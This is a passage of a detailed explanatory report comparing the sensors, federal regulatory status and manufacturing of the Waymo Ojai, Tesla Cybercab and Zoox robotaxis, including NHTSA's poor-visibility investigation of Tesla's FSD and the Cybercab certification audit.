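Each corner's view is blocked in a different quarter, so three of the four corners have a clear view of any distant object. If one corner fails, at least two still cover every direction. The corners are also better placed than the middle of a roof for seeing past a parked truck, because they reach the edge of the area the truck hides sooner.

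When Zoox unveiled the vehicle in 2020, its computer used Nvidia processors. Zoox may have changed that hardware since.

### How software combines the signals

Software that combines data from several types of sensor first has to make their measurements comparable. To do this, it needs the exact position and angle of each sensor on the vehicle and the exact time of each reading. At 65 mph a car covers almost 3 m in a tenth of a second, so readings taken by two sensors a tenth of a second apart will put the same parked car in different places unless the software corrects for the movement.

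In a process called fusion, the software then places all the data in one shared map around the vehicle, often a grid viewed from above. In one common design, neural networks first extract patterns from the images, the point cloud and the radar echoes separately. Another network then combines those patterns in the grid and produces a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and type.

A simple case shows why it helps. Suppose a camera puts a car at 60 m with a typical error of 5 m, and radar puts it at 54 m with a typical error of 1 m. The best combined estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its squared error:

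d = (60/5² + 54/1²) / (1/5² + 1/1²) ≈ 54.2 m

The combined error is slightly under 1 m. The camera's less precise reading barely changes the result, but the camera can still identify the object as a car. Modern networks learn their weighting from data instead of using this formula, but the principle is similar.

Tesla's software has to build the same map from video alone. A neural network combines the images from all the cameras into a three-dimensional description of the space around the car, and estimates which parts are occupied and how they are moving. It keeps information from earlier frames, which helps with objects that pass behind something else. During training, Tesla can calculate more accurate estimates than the car could have made at the time, because recorded clips include later frames in which the objects were closer. The network learns to predict those estimates from the earlier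 images.

The network learns what a truck at 80 m looks like from a very large number of images of trucks, so it does not need to apply the pixel formula or any other explicit rule. It may make mistakes with unusual objects and poor images, because it has fewer examples of them to learn from.

### The case for cameras alone

Price is the most obvious argument for using cameras alone, and it affects how many cars Tesla can afford to build. The older, more philosophical argument is that people drive by sight, without lidar, on roads whose signs, signals and lane markings are designed for eyes. If a network can extract as much from video as a brain can, it should drive at least as well as an attentive person, because it has eight views at once and doesn't tire.

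Human drivers show that driving by vision is possible, but not that a particular set of cameras and a particular computer are good enough. Humans also crash in fog and low sun. They have some advantages over a camera fixed to a pillar, since they can squint, lower a visor or lean to one side when dazzled.

A more technical objection to extra sensors is that their readings can conflict. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article based on public information, summarizes Elon Musk's often-expressed view that the ambiguity from conflicting readings creates more risk than relying on one type of sensor. The weighted average above resolves the conflict only when two sensors detect the same object but measure different distances. If lidar detects an object and the cameras show an empty road, there is no second distance to average. The object may be a dark tire on dark asphalt,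 which the cameras missed, or a cloud of spray. Braking hard for spray on a freeway can cause a rear-end crash.

But without a second sensor to disagree with them, the cameras can still miss the tire, and the car has no other measurement to reveal the error. The objection to a second sensor is strongest when that sensor is poor, as ordinary car radar was when Tesla gave it up in 2021. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays Electrek's reporting, Tesla's engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He later wrote privately that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but that no satisfactory radar existed. 试驾备忘录 reports that Tesla later developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars before dropping that too.

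Tesla's best argument for using cameras alone is perhaps its training data. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which comes to about 206 million miles a day. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles in total when it introduced the Ojai's hardware early in 2026. Tesla can search its fleet for rare events on a scale that no other robotaxi company can match, and its consumer cars use broadly the same kind of sensors as the Cybercab. If Tesla added lidar, most of its existing recordings would lack data from the new sensor.

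The two mileage figures measure different things. People were driving for most of Tesla's miles, and the company can keep only a small part of the video. More miles also add little if hard conditions are rare in the video it keeps. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in its training sets for detecting poor visibility. The answer would be better evidence on this argument than the mileage is.

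### The case for several types of sensor

The main argument for adding lidar and radar to cameras is that the three types of sensor fail for different reasons. Darkness affects cameras but not lidar, while fog affects both but hardly affects radar. Waymo calls this redundancy essential for backup and for unexpected weather.

Adding lidar to cameras helps less if both tend to fail in the same conditions. Suppose cameras miss an important object once in 10,000 encounters and lidar misses it once in 1,000. If the failures were unrelated, both would miss it once in 10 million encounters. But suppose the cameras' misses happen mostly in thick fog, and lidar also misses the object in half of those misses. Both would then miss it once in 20,000 encounters, which is only twice as good as cameras alone. Claims about redundancy that multiply failure rates are far too optimistic when failures overlap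 this much. For the same reason, radar, the cheapest addition and the one Tesla removed, may contribute more than lidar in the conditions where cameras do worst.

Lidar's distance measurements are useful even in good weather because lidar can detect an object without recognizing it. An overturned trailer or a fallen mattress reflects a laser pulse whether or not the training data included anything like it. Tesla's camera network has also learned to mark space as occupied without identifying the object there, but it has to infer this from appearance.

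Extra sensors do not make a vehicle fit for all weather, though. Zoox has the widest range of sensor types of the three, but its paid service still stops in heavy rain and snow. Tires have less grip in those conditions, and other drivers become less predictable. Waymo says its sixth-generation system will let it expand into places with extreme winters, but it will need to demonstrate this in service.

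### What perception benchmarks can show

Researchers compare the two approaches by running software on recorded drives and counting how many objects it finds. One widely used collection, nuScenes, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. People have marked the true position of each vehicle, pedestrian and other object.

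BEVFusion, a system that Liu and colleagues published in 2022, combines cameras with lidar and reached a mean average precision of 70.2% on the nuScenes test. This measure is higher when a system finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. StreamPETR, a camera-only system that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, reached 62.0%. On the broader nuScenes score, which also counts errors in position, size, direction and speed, the gap was smaller, with BEVFusion at 72.9% and StreamPETR at 67.6%. StreamPETR's broader score was about level with that of CenterPoint, a well-known lidar-only system from 2021.

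These results support both sides to some extent. Fusion was clearly better, but cameras alone had come much closer than many engineers expected a few years earlier. Both systems are now old, and they used different equipment from the 2026 vehicles. The nuScenes cameras record about 1.4 megapixels, and the lidar has only 32 beams. More recent research would change the size of the gap, but this kind of test would still have the same limits.

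The nuScenes test leaves out objects that produced no lidar or radar returns, so it cannot penalize a fused system for missing objects that only a camera could find. The dataset is also small, with under six hours of driving, whereas serious crashes happen many thousands of driving hours apart. The score also counts a parked car 40 m away and a child 10 m ahead as one object each, although missing the child is much more dangerous.

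Benchmarks of this kind also don't measure how the vehicle responds to what it detects. A car can miss a pedestrian in one frame, find her in the next and brake comfortably. A car that detects everything can still pull out in front of a truck because it predicted the truck's path badly. Detection scores are useful for choosing between two versions of the same software, but they cannot rank the Ojai, the Cybercab and the Zoox robotaxi for safety, which also depends on their planning software, brakes and operating domains.

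In particular, the scores do not show whether a car slows down when its view gets worse. A camera-only car does not have to match radar in fog to be safe, provided that it can stop within the distance it can see. The stopping distance is

s = vτ + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, τ the reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second and firm braking at 5 m/s², a car that can see 100 m ahead can safely drive at 65 mph. If fog or glare cuts that to 40 m, it has to slow to about 40 mph. Tesla's updated plan for emergency crews, as 网通社 reports it, says the Cybercab can use roads with limits up to 85 mph, where the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 163 m.

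Tesla could accept the inconvenience of a slower taxi, but a car that keeps its speed because the software has not detected that the cameras are failing is dangerous. NHTSA has spent two years investigating nearly the same problem in Tesla's consumer cars.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

The investigation concerns the supervised version of Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's opening document. By then it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

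When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA suspects that this software is defective. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

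Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's internal data may have hidden other crashes.

Tesla has a second remedy, which it calls direct photon counting. A camera normally converts its raw measurements into a picture suited to human eyes, which can discard detail in very bright or very dark areas. Feeding the raw measurements to the network preserves that detail. Tesla said in April 2025 that the method eliminates the loss of performance from glare. It plausibly helps a good deal, but it cannot recover detail where pixels have reached their maximum or where fog or dust has blocked the light. In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the feature or to which cars.

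On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. One asked for the emails, test records and reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had already supplied. NHTSA wrote that the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects it to the decision to remove radar. The document's contents are not public, and it could describe anything from a few incidents to a systematic comparison.

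Other requests may be more informative. NHTSA asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked about changes meant to reduce false alarms, and what Tesla gave up in making them. Making any detector of poor visibility less sensitive means the car slows less often for harmless patches of sunlight, but the detector also misses more real danger.

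NHTSA also asked whether public statements by Tesla and Musk were accurate, including Tesla's statement that the supervised system "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's statement that it could operate in all conditions.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the radar document, photon counting and the individual crashes. The investigation was still open in early December, and NHTSA had not announced a recall. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla declines to act, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

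The investigation is the most relevant official evidence on camera-only driving in poor visibility, and it counts against Tesla's claim that cameras and software have already solved the problem. However, nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, and the investigation includes no comparison with cars that have lidar or radar. It also does not cover the Cybercab, whose software and camera washers may well perform better. A driver in a consumer car has a moment to react to a late warning, but the Cybercab has no driver, so its software has to recognize the poor view early enough to slow down or stop by itself.

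试驾备忘录 reports that version 15 of Tesla's FSD controls speed better in bad weather, and gives November as its release date. However, 网通社 reported on 22 November that Tesla expected to release it in December.

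## Steering wheels, pedals and federal approval

The US government does not approve car designs before they go on sale. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and each manufacturer declares that its own vehicles meet them, a practice called self-certification. NHTSA checks afterwards by testing cars or demanding the company's evidence, and it can order a recall. In Europe, an approval authority must approve a new model before it goes on sale.

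Self-certification lets a company launch a new design quickly, but the company carries the legal risk. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, notes that a company breaks the law if it certifies a car when reasonable care would have shown that the certificate was materially false. The law also covers putting a vehicle into interstate commerce, so a robotaxi company needs a valid certificate or an exemption even if it sells only rides.

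### Standards written for human drivers

The first federal safety standards took effect in 1968, and many current ones still describe a car by what its driver sees, touches and presses. For example, one test in the brake standard, FMVSS No. 135, requires a passenger car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 m while the test driver presses the pedal with no more than a set force. A car without a pedal couldn't be tested this way, even if it could stop in much less than 70 m. The standard also separately requires a foot control.

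In March 2022, NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without a driver's seat or steering wheel. For example, a front-left passenger no longer needs an airbag designed around a wheel. The agency left the standards on brakes, mirrors and lights for later. In a 2025 letter to NHTSA, Zoox argued that the 2022 change accepted that at least some manual controls were unnecessary, which could make the remaining requirements look ambiguous.

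Waymo kept the steering wheel and pedals. Zoox left them out, certified that its vehicle met the federal standards anyway, and eventually asked for an exemption. Tesla also left them out and is defending its certification that the Cybercab complies.

### Waymo keeps the wheel

Waymo faced this problem before either of its rivals. In 2014, when it was still Google's self-driving car project, it showed a small two-seat prototype designed to have no steering wheel or pedals. Google had to fit removable ones to test the car on public roads. In February 2016, NHTSA told Google in a letter that it would treat the self-driving system as the car's "driver" for the purposes of several standards. But it would not interpret the requirement for a foot-operated brake as flexibly, and said Google would need an exemption or a rule change. The project, by then called Waymo, retired the prototype in 2017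 and has used vehicles with ordinary controls since.

The Ojai continues that policy. It has a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, so it can meet the existing standards without an exemption or a novel legal argument, and no annual limit applies. Waymo must ensure that the van still complies after it adds equipment in Arizona. The company is also subject to a separate federal rule on Chinese vehicle technology.

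The controls take up room that passengers could use, and they add a wheel, a steering column, two pedals and a driver's airbag to every van. These parts need maintenance even though they are rarely used, and a curious rider can reach them.

The Ojai's steering wheel and pedals let a technician drive the van around a depot, a specialist supervise it in a new city, and someone drive it away after a breakdown. Zoox has to do this with remote driving.

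Removing the Ojai's steering wheel later would be harder legally than mechanically. Federal law bars manufacturers and certain other businesses from disabling equipment that a standard requires, so Waymo could not certify an Ojai with its controls and then remove them for service. Waymo described a future cabin without a wheel or pedals when it announced its partnership with Geely in 2021. To build such a vehicle today, it would need an exemption like Zoox's.

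### Zoox's certificate and the 2022–2025 investigation

Zoox announced in July 2022 that it had certified its vehicle as meeting every applicable standard. NHTSA (2025) described the company as "an outlier in the industry" for doing this instead of seeking an exemption. The agency had doubted the claim after seeing published pictures of the vehicle.

On 6 September 2022 NHTSA issued Zoox a Special Order, a legally binding demand for information, and Zoox answered two months later. In March 2023 the agency opened an audit query, an investigation of how a company reached its certification, covering 64 vehicles. Its staff inspected two of them. The inspection report, which NHTSA sent Zoox in December 2024, listed multiple "apparent noncompliances".

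Zoox and NHTSA continued to disagree about what the law required. In its letter of 5 June 2025, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith on a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It acknowledged NHTSA's position that certain hand and foot controls, and aids such as wipers and mirrors, are required even in a vehicle that no human will drive. Zoox thought the agency could resolve any ambiguity by issuing an interpretation, but NHTSA held that only an exemption would be sufficient, and Zoox asked for one.

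NHTSA exempted Zoox's vehicles under a provision for research and demonstrations, which it had historically applied to imported vehicles. From 2016 to 2024 the agency exempted 347 imported automated vehicles this way, and in April 2025 it opened the same route to vehicles built in the United States. It granted Zoox's request on 4 August 2025 and closed the investigation. Zoox had to cover up or remove every statement that its vehicles met all the standards.

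The exemption let Zoox carry the public, but NHTSA barred it from earning revenue from fares, subscriptions or delivery fees, even though Zoox had pointed out that the law does not expressly forbid commercial activity in a demonstration.

NHTSA (2025) attached 28 conditions to the permission. They give a fairly detailed picture of how the agency supervises a vehicle that it has not accepted as compliant:

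- Zoox could run at most 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of service and discussed the results with NHTSA.
- The vehicles had to stay on approved roads with speed limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. They could not operate in heavy rain, heavy fog, snow or winds above 25 mph.
- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty and ready to stop any vehicle. Remote driving was allowed only for short tasks such as recovering or repositioning a vehicle, and staff had to be available to go to any vehicle in person.
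- Children under 8 could not ride, and those under 18 needed an adult with them.

Zoox had one business day to tell NHTSA about a crash or an injury, and five for lesser events, such as a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. Each month it also had to list every unplanned request for remote help, every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds and every acceleration or braking above half the force of gravity. Braking at that threshold is about as hard as the "firm braking" in the earlier stopping-distance example, so the reports would include many uncomfortable stops as well as near misses.

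These reports are more useful than crash counts alone for a small fleet. Fifty vehicles might go months without a serious crash, but they will brake hard and need help often enough for NHTSA to see whether a new software version performs better or worse.

### The exemption that allows Zoox to charge

The demonstration exemption was due to expire on 4 August 2026. On 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after receiving it, Zoox applied for a replacement, this time under Part 555. This regulation allows a manufacturer to sell or commercially deploy a limited number of vehicles that do not meet certain standards.

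To get an exemption, a company must qualify under one of four legal grounds and show that the exemption would serve the public interest. NHTSA asked Zoox for more information about the vehicle, its self-driving system and its operations, then invited public comments from March to 10 April 2026. It announced the grant on 30 July, a little over eleven months after Zoox applied. By comparison, General Motors applied for an exemption for the Cruise Origin in February 2022 and still had no decision when it halted the vehicle in July 2024.

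Zoox's exemption covers parts of eight standards. The table gives the general subject of each, not the exact clauses from which Zoox is exempt.

| Standard | What it normally deals with |
|---|---|
| No. 103 | Clearing frost and mist from the windshield |
| No. 104 | Windshield wipers and washers |
| No. 108 | The position, color and operation of lights and reflectors |
| No. 111 | Mirrors and the backup camera's picture |
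| No. 135 | Braking performance and brake controls |
| No. 201 | Protection for people who strike the inside of the car |
| No. 205 | The strength and clarity of window glass |
| No. 208 | Seat belts, airbags and crash-test limits |

Standards Nos. 103, 104 and 111 exist mainly so that a driver can see out, and No. 205 exists partly for that reason. Zoox's software relies on sensors mounted outside the cabin, so a misted window does not affect its driving. The exemptions on crash protection deserve more scrutiny, because passengers can be injured in a crash whoever is driving.

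Zoox chose the legal ground of equal overall safety, which required it to show that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. Because the test is overall safety, a company can offset one feature against another. Zoox doesn't have to prove that a vehicle without mirrors is as safe as the same vehicle with them if its sensors and software more than make up for the loss.

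Driving records alone could not have settled that question. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. At that rate, even the 3 million miles Zoox had covered by August 2026 would be expected to include only about 0.04 deaths. NHTSA therefore had to rely heavily on engineering analysis. Zoox kept parts of its application confidential, but the public file includes the owner's manual, the guide for emergency crews and a redacted set of Zoox's answers to the agency.

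Zoox's exemption lasts from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period, or 5,000 in all. NHTSA can set terms that apply for a vehicle's whole useful life, even after the exemption ends. Zoox must keep its remote staff in the United States.

NHTSA (2026) added an "enhanced oversight" condition, under which the agency issues Operational Authorizations. These set where and how the vehicles may drive, and the agency can widen them as the technology matures. The law firm Baker Donelson explains that a manufacturer can start building and deploying vehicles immediately under an initial authorization and ask for changes later. If the agency instead fixed all the terms at the outset, strict terms would hold a good system back for two years, while loose terms would give it broad permission before it had much of a record.

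The same approach answers part of an objection from organized labor. The Transportation Trades Department of the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, wanted NHTSA to review and approve any change to the operating domain in advance (TTD, 2026). This approach comes close to that, because NHTSA has to widen the authorization before the operating domain can expand.

TTD also asked for a binding rule that Zoox keep operational control of its vehicles at all times. Zoox had told the agency in 2025 that it would run the fleet itself and not sell vehicles to others, which would have the same effect as long as its plans don't change. The unions also wanted data on Zoox's safety workforce and a ban on marketing the vehicles to public transport agencies, though the ban seems to be at least as much about jobs as about safety.

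TTD's strongest point is its request for incident data covering malfunctions, remote interventions, lost connections and "clustering", when several robotaxis stop near one another and block a street. The 2025 conditions already required reports on most of these, but only for individual vehicles. Because clustering involves several vehicles, an agency that looks at each one separately could miss it.

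### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab complies with all applicable standards, a position Zoox abandoned for its own robotaxi. According to WardsAuto, Tesla had not applied for a Part 555 exemption when the agency began investigating.

The reason is probably scale. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Musk's strategy depends on building Cybercabs by the millions. Under the allowance of 2,500 a year, building a million would take 400 years. NHTSA estimated that the investigation covered 1,000 Cybercabs in early September. If Tesla built most of them after continuous production began in April, it was making about 200 a month, or 2,400 a year, so even its slow start would nearly have used up the allowance.

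NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002 on 3 September 2026, the day the paid service began, and announced it the next day. Its opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), says the cars lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls" and that Tesla may have decided some standards did not apply.

A week later the agency sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests. Tesla must answer under oath, and Lambert puts the maximum penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully at $139 million. The order contains no finding that the Cybercab breaks a standard.

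Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) summarizes the main requests. NHTSA wants to know whether a person can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls when it certified the car. If so, Tesla has to explain how it could remove them without breaking the ban on disabling required equipment. Tesla also has to hand over any evidence that the car fails a standard, including results from tests it considers invalid.

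Tesla originally had until 30 September to respond. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) found that the public version of Tesla's response is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential. Companies often withhold technical details, as Zoox did, but Zoox's legal position was public. On 3 December IT之家 reported no further developments in the case.

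### Inapplicable or violated?

Tesla's answer is confidential, so its exact argument is unknown. NHTSA evidently expects the company to argue that some requirements do not apply to a car with no driver, because the agency asked Tesla to list every requirement the company had set aside and justify each decision.

The argument is more convincing for some requirements than for others. Under the lighting standard, turning the steering wheel must cancel the turn signal. One can read this as a rule for cars that have steering wheels. In a car without one, the software can switch the signal off after the turn, which has the same effect.

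The brake standard is much harder for Tesla to meet. It requires that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control." The standard applies to passenger cars, including the Cybercab, and this requirement makes no exception for cars without a driver. NHTSA reminded Tesla in the Special Order that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with this requirement without a foot-operated brake.

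Tesla could reply that the sentence requiring a foot-operated brake control makes sense only if there is a driver to use it. The pedal lets a driver stop the car, and in a Cybercab the software does that through wires. A pedal could make the car less safe, because a passenger might press it by accident. This is quite a strong argument about what the rules should be, and NHTSA now proposes to drop the requirement.

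The argument that manufacturers can decide for themselves when a requirement serves no purpose in their design has a serious weakness as a reading of the rules. Congress created an exemption procedure for vehicles that are just as safe without meeting a standard, and Zoox used it. If manufacturers could make that decision themselves, they would seldom need an exemption, and the limit of 2,500 vehicles would restrict very little.

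Temporary controls would give Tesla another defense. If its engineers plugged in a pedal unit for the brake tests and unplugged it before the car went into service, the car would have met the standard during the test. But the standards are meant to protect people on the road, so a certificate is of little use if it describes a different configuration from the one carrying passengers. NHTSA's questions about removal address this possibility, although nothing public shows that Tesla did this.

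NHTSA's treatment of Zoox also counts against Tesla. The agency considered a similar reading of the standards for more than two years and didn't accept it. Tesla may have fewer requirements to dispute, since its passengers face forward and its car has an ordinary front and rear. But a certificate covers all applicable standards, so losing on the brake pedal alone would invalidate it.

Zoox's case never produced a court ruling, however, and a judge might not adopt NHTSA's view. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that courts should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only when the text is genuinely ambiguous. A court might well find the turn signal requirement ambiguous or side with Tesla. The plain wording of the foot control requirement favors NHTSA, so the agency would hardly need deference on that point.

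Timing may be the more important difference from Zoox's case. NHTSA took 21 months to send Zoox an inspection report after opening its audit query in March 2023. At the same pace, Tesla would receive one in June 2028. NHTSA has started faster this time, issuing its Special Order within a week, but Tesla can reasonably hope that the standards will change before the investigation ends. Axios describes Tesla as betting that either its interpretation of the rules will prevail or the rules will change. On an earnings call before the launch, Tesla's Lars Moravy said of NHTSA, "I feel like we have a partner there".

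### New federal rules

NHTSA is changing the standards one subject at a time. By September 2026 it had begun work on eight sets of changes, including those for brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. When it announced the Tesla investigation, NHTSA stressed that the existing standards "remain in force" until it finishes changing them.

In late June, NHTSA proposed removing the brake-pedal requirement only for vehicles designed never to have a human driver (Alvarez, 2026, *NHTSA moves to drop manual brake-pedal requirement for driverless-only vehicles*). Those vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances. A robotaxi that keeps manual controls, such as the Ojai, would stay under the existing rules.

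Dividing the standard this way is sensible because how quickly a car stops matters to everyone on the road, whereas brake controls matter only if a person has to use them. The lighting changes follow the same logic by letting the vehicle control its own turn signals and hazard lights. IT之家 reports that manufacturers could also fit turquoise lamps to show that a car is driving itself without supervision, which would help police and other drivers know what to expect.

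None of these changes was final in early December. IT之家 counted six standards for which NHTSA had published proposals. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said at a recent workshop that its engineers and lawyers were working on final versions and that he hoped to issue them soon, but he gave no date. In July he had said the agency would "absolutely" consider no longer requiring steering wheels in driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

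NHTSA issued 14 final rules on vehicle standards on 3 June 2026, but they are separate from these proposals and did not settle whether a car needs a brake pedal. According to the law firm Covington (2026), they removed obsolete text, including some from a standard on how far a steering column may move backward in a crash.

The agency is also working on its first standard for how well an automated driving system drives. Test vehicles and dummy pedestrians would create traffic situations, and NHTSA has already run pilot tests at a mock intersection with several companies it has not named. At present, a company can certify a driverless car's lights, glass and seat belts without passing any federal driving test. It will be hard to make the test repeatable without making it so predictable that companies train their software to pass it.

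NHTSA's July package also included a smaller change, a rule to let its administrator apply a temporary exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect. This helps any company that has built a fleet while waiting for a decision, and it could matter a great deal to Tesla, which had built about 1,000 Cybercabs before the investigation began.

### Bills to raise the cap

NHTSA cannot raise the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year by itself, because Congress wrote it into law. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never passed a matching bill. Early in 2026, House members took up a new bill of the same name that would raise the limit to 90,000.

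The limit was still 2,500 when Axios compared Tesla and Zoox in September. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

A higher limit would let Zoox plan to build many more vehicles, but the company would still have to apply for an exemption, satisfy NHTSA about overall safety and accept conditions. Raising the limit is therefore a smaller step than changing the standards, and it leaves the agency with more control over each company.

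### What each outcome would mean

If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certificate under the present rules, Tesla can build as many Cybercabs as its factory allows. Zoox would have good reason to object, because it gave up much the same argument and accepted a limit on vehicle numbers. Zoox could try to certify its next vehicles itself, though their facing seats and two-way lighting might still need exemptions. Waymo could ask Zeekr for a version of the Ojai without manual controls. NHTSA seems unlikely to accept the certificate, however, because it would have to explain why the foot-brake sentence does not mean what the agency told Google in 2016 and Tesla in September.

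A finding of noncompliance before the rules change would hurt Tesla most. Federal law normally requires a manufacturer to recall noncompliant vehicles and fix them, and Tesla cannot add a brake pedal with a software update. It could ask NHTSA to rule that the missing pedal is inconsequential to safety, which would spare it the recall, or it could apply for an exemption. An application filed in December 2026 would succeed in November 2027 if it took as long as Zoox's, and the exemption would have the same limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. In the meantime, Tesla could expand with Model Ys and the steering-wheel version of the Cybercab.

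Private sales would complicate a recall. EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reports that Tesla aims to deliver the first cars to customers by the end of the year. Tesla can withdraw its own taxis in a day, but it would have to find a remedy for owners whose cars cannot be driven manually.

NHTSA will most likely finish at least some of its new rules before it finishes dealing with Tesla. Cybercabs built after those rules take effect could then meet them without any dispute over whether they apply. The compliance of earlier cars would remain in doubt, because each car is certified to the standards in force on the day it was made. NHTSA could still seek a penalty for those cars, but it would have less reason to take them off the road for lacking a pedal that new cars no longer needed.

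Zoox would gain from the same rules, but perhaps more slowly. Four of the eight standards in its exemption cover brakes, wipers, lighting and mirrors. Zoox can drop the exemption, and the limit that comes with it, only when its vehicle complies with all eight. Until then, Zoox would benefit more than either rival if Congress raised the limit.

Waymo has the least at stake in federal decisions on vehicle controls. The Ojai has a steering wheel, so it is legal however regulators rule on Tesla's Cybercab, and the new rules would let Waymo leave the wheel out of a later van. They would also reduce Waymo's current advantage, because Tesla and Zoox could then expand without the legal limits and doubts that Waymo has avoided by keeping the wheel.

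## Factories, imports and the price of each vehicle

Besides legal permission, a robotaxi company needs to build enough vehicles at a cost that fares can repay. Waymo imports its van mostly built from China and finishes it in Arizona. Tesla makes the Cybercab in Texas on a new kind of assembly line, and Zoox has its own small plant in California.

### Waymo's two-stage production

Zeekr designed the Ojai in Sweden and builds the base vehicle in Ningbo, a port city south of Shanghai. According to TTNews' *Waymo to Deploy New Ojai Robotaxi to Expand Public Rides*, Waymo completes it in Mesa with Magna International, a Canadian company that makes parts and whole cars for other brands.

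Waymo works with carmakers so that base vehicles arrive "Waymo Driver ready", which presumably means that mounting points and wiring are already in place. Installing the sensors in Ningbo would probably take less work, because staff could run cables before fitting the interior trim. But Waymo would have to send its most valuable hardware to China, and federal rules on Chinese vehicle technology would make the finished vehicles hard to import.

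The Mesa plant can also equip other models. In May 2025 it was equipping Jaguars, and Waymo said a finished car could drive itself off the site and pick up its first passenger within 30 minutes.

Waymo says the plant is beginning to scale towards tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Building 20,000 a year would mean finishing 80 every working day, or one every 12 minutes over two eight-hour shifts. Waymo has not published its actual output. The Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) relays reports that about 5,100 vans could leave China for Waymo by the end of 2026, an average of about 20 per working day. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reports a plan to have thousands on the road by then, but only about 300 were in the commercial fleet in late August.

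### Tesla's "unboxed" assembly line

On an ordinary assembly line, robots weld the body into a closed shell and the paint shop coats it. Workers then reach in through the door openings to fit the seats, carpets and dashboard, so only a few people can work on one car at a time.

Tesla calls its alternative "unboxed" manufacturing. *Tesla shares first video of Cybercab's unboxed manufacturing process* (Alvarez, 2026) describes how the company splits the car into modules, assembles them on parallel lines and joins them at the end. A robot can bolt a seat to an open floor from any side, without reaching through a door. Tesla says the method halves the size of the line.

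Several features of the Cybercab suit this method. Its injection-molded body panels remove the need for a traditional paint shop, one of the most expensive parts of a car factory. Each wheel has its own electric brake actuator, so workers joining the modules have no brake pipes to connect and fill with fluid. The steering also works by wire. The 48-volt electrical system needs a quarter of the current of a 12-volt system to deliver the same power, so its cables can be thinner and lighter.

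Musk wants a Cybercab to leave the line every ten seconds. This interval, the cycle time, is much shorter than the time it takes to build each car. A simple formula connects the two:

N = W / T

Here N is the number of cars in progress, W the time each one spends in production and T the cycle time. If a car takes five hours from start to finish, a ten-second line has 1,800 cars in progress. Work at each station must be finished within ten seconds, and a fault at one station can soon stop the others.

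A production line that finished a car every ten seconds and never stopped would make about 3.15 million cars a year. *Tesla Cybercab Production Will Begin In April 2026, Elon Musk Says* (Kothari, 2025) reports that Musk spoke of a theoretical 5 million, which would require a car every 6.3 seconds or more than one line. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk suggested that one every five seconds might eventually be possible, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026). He gave no date for reaching even the ten-second target.

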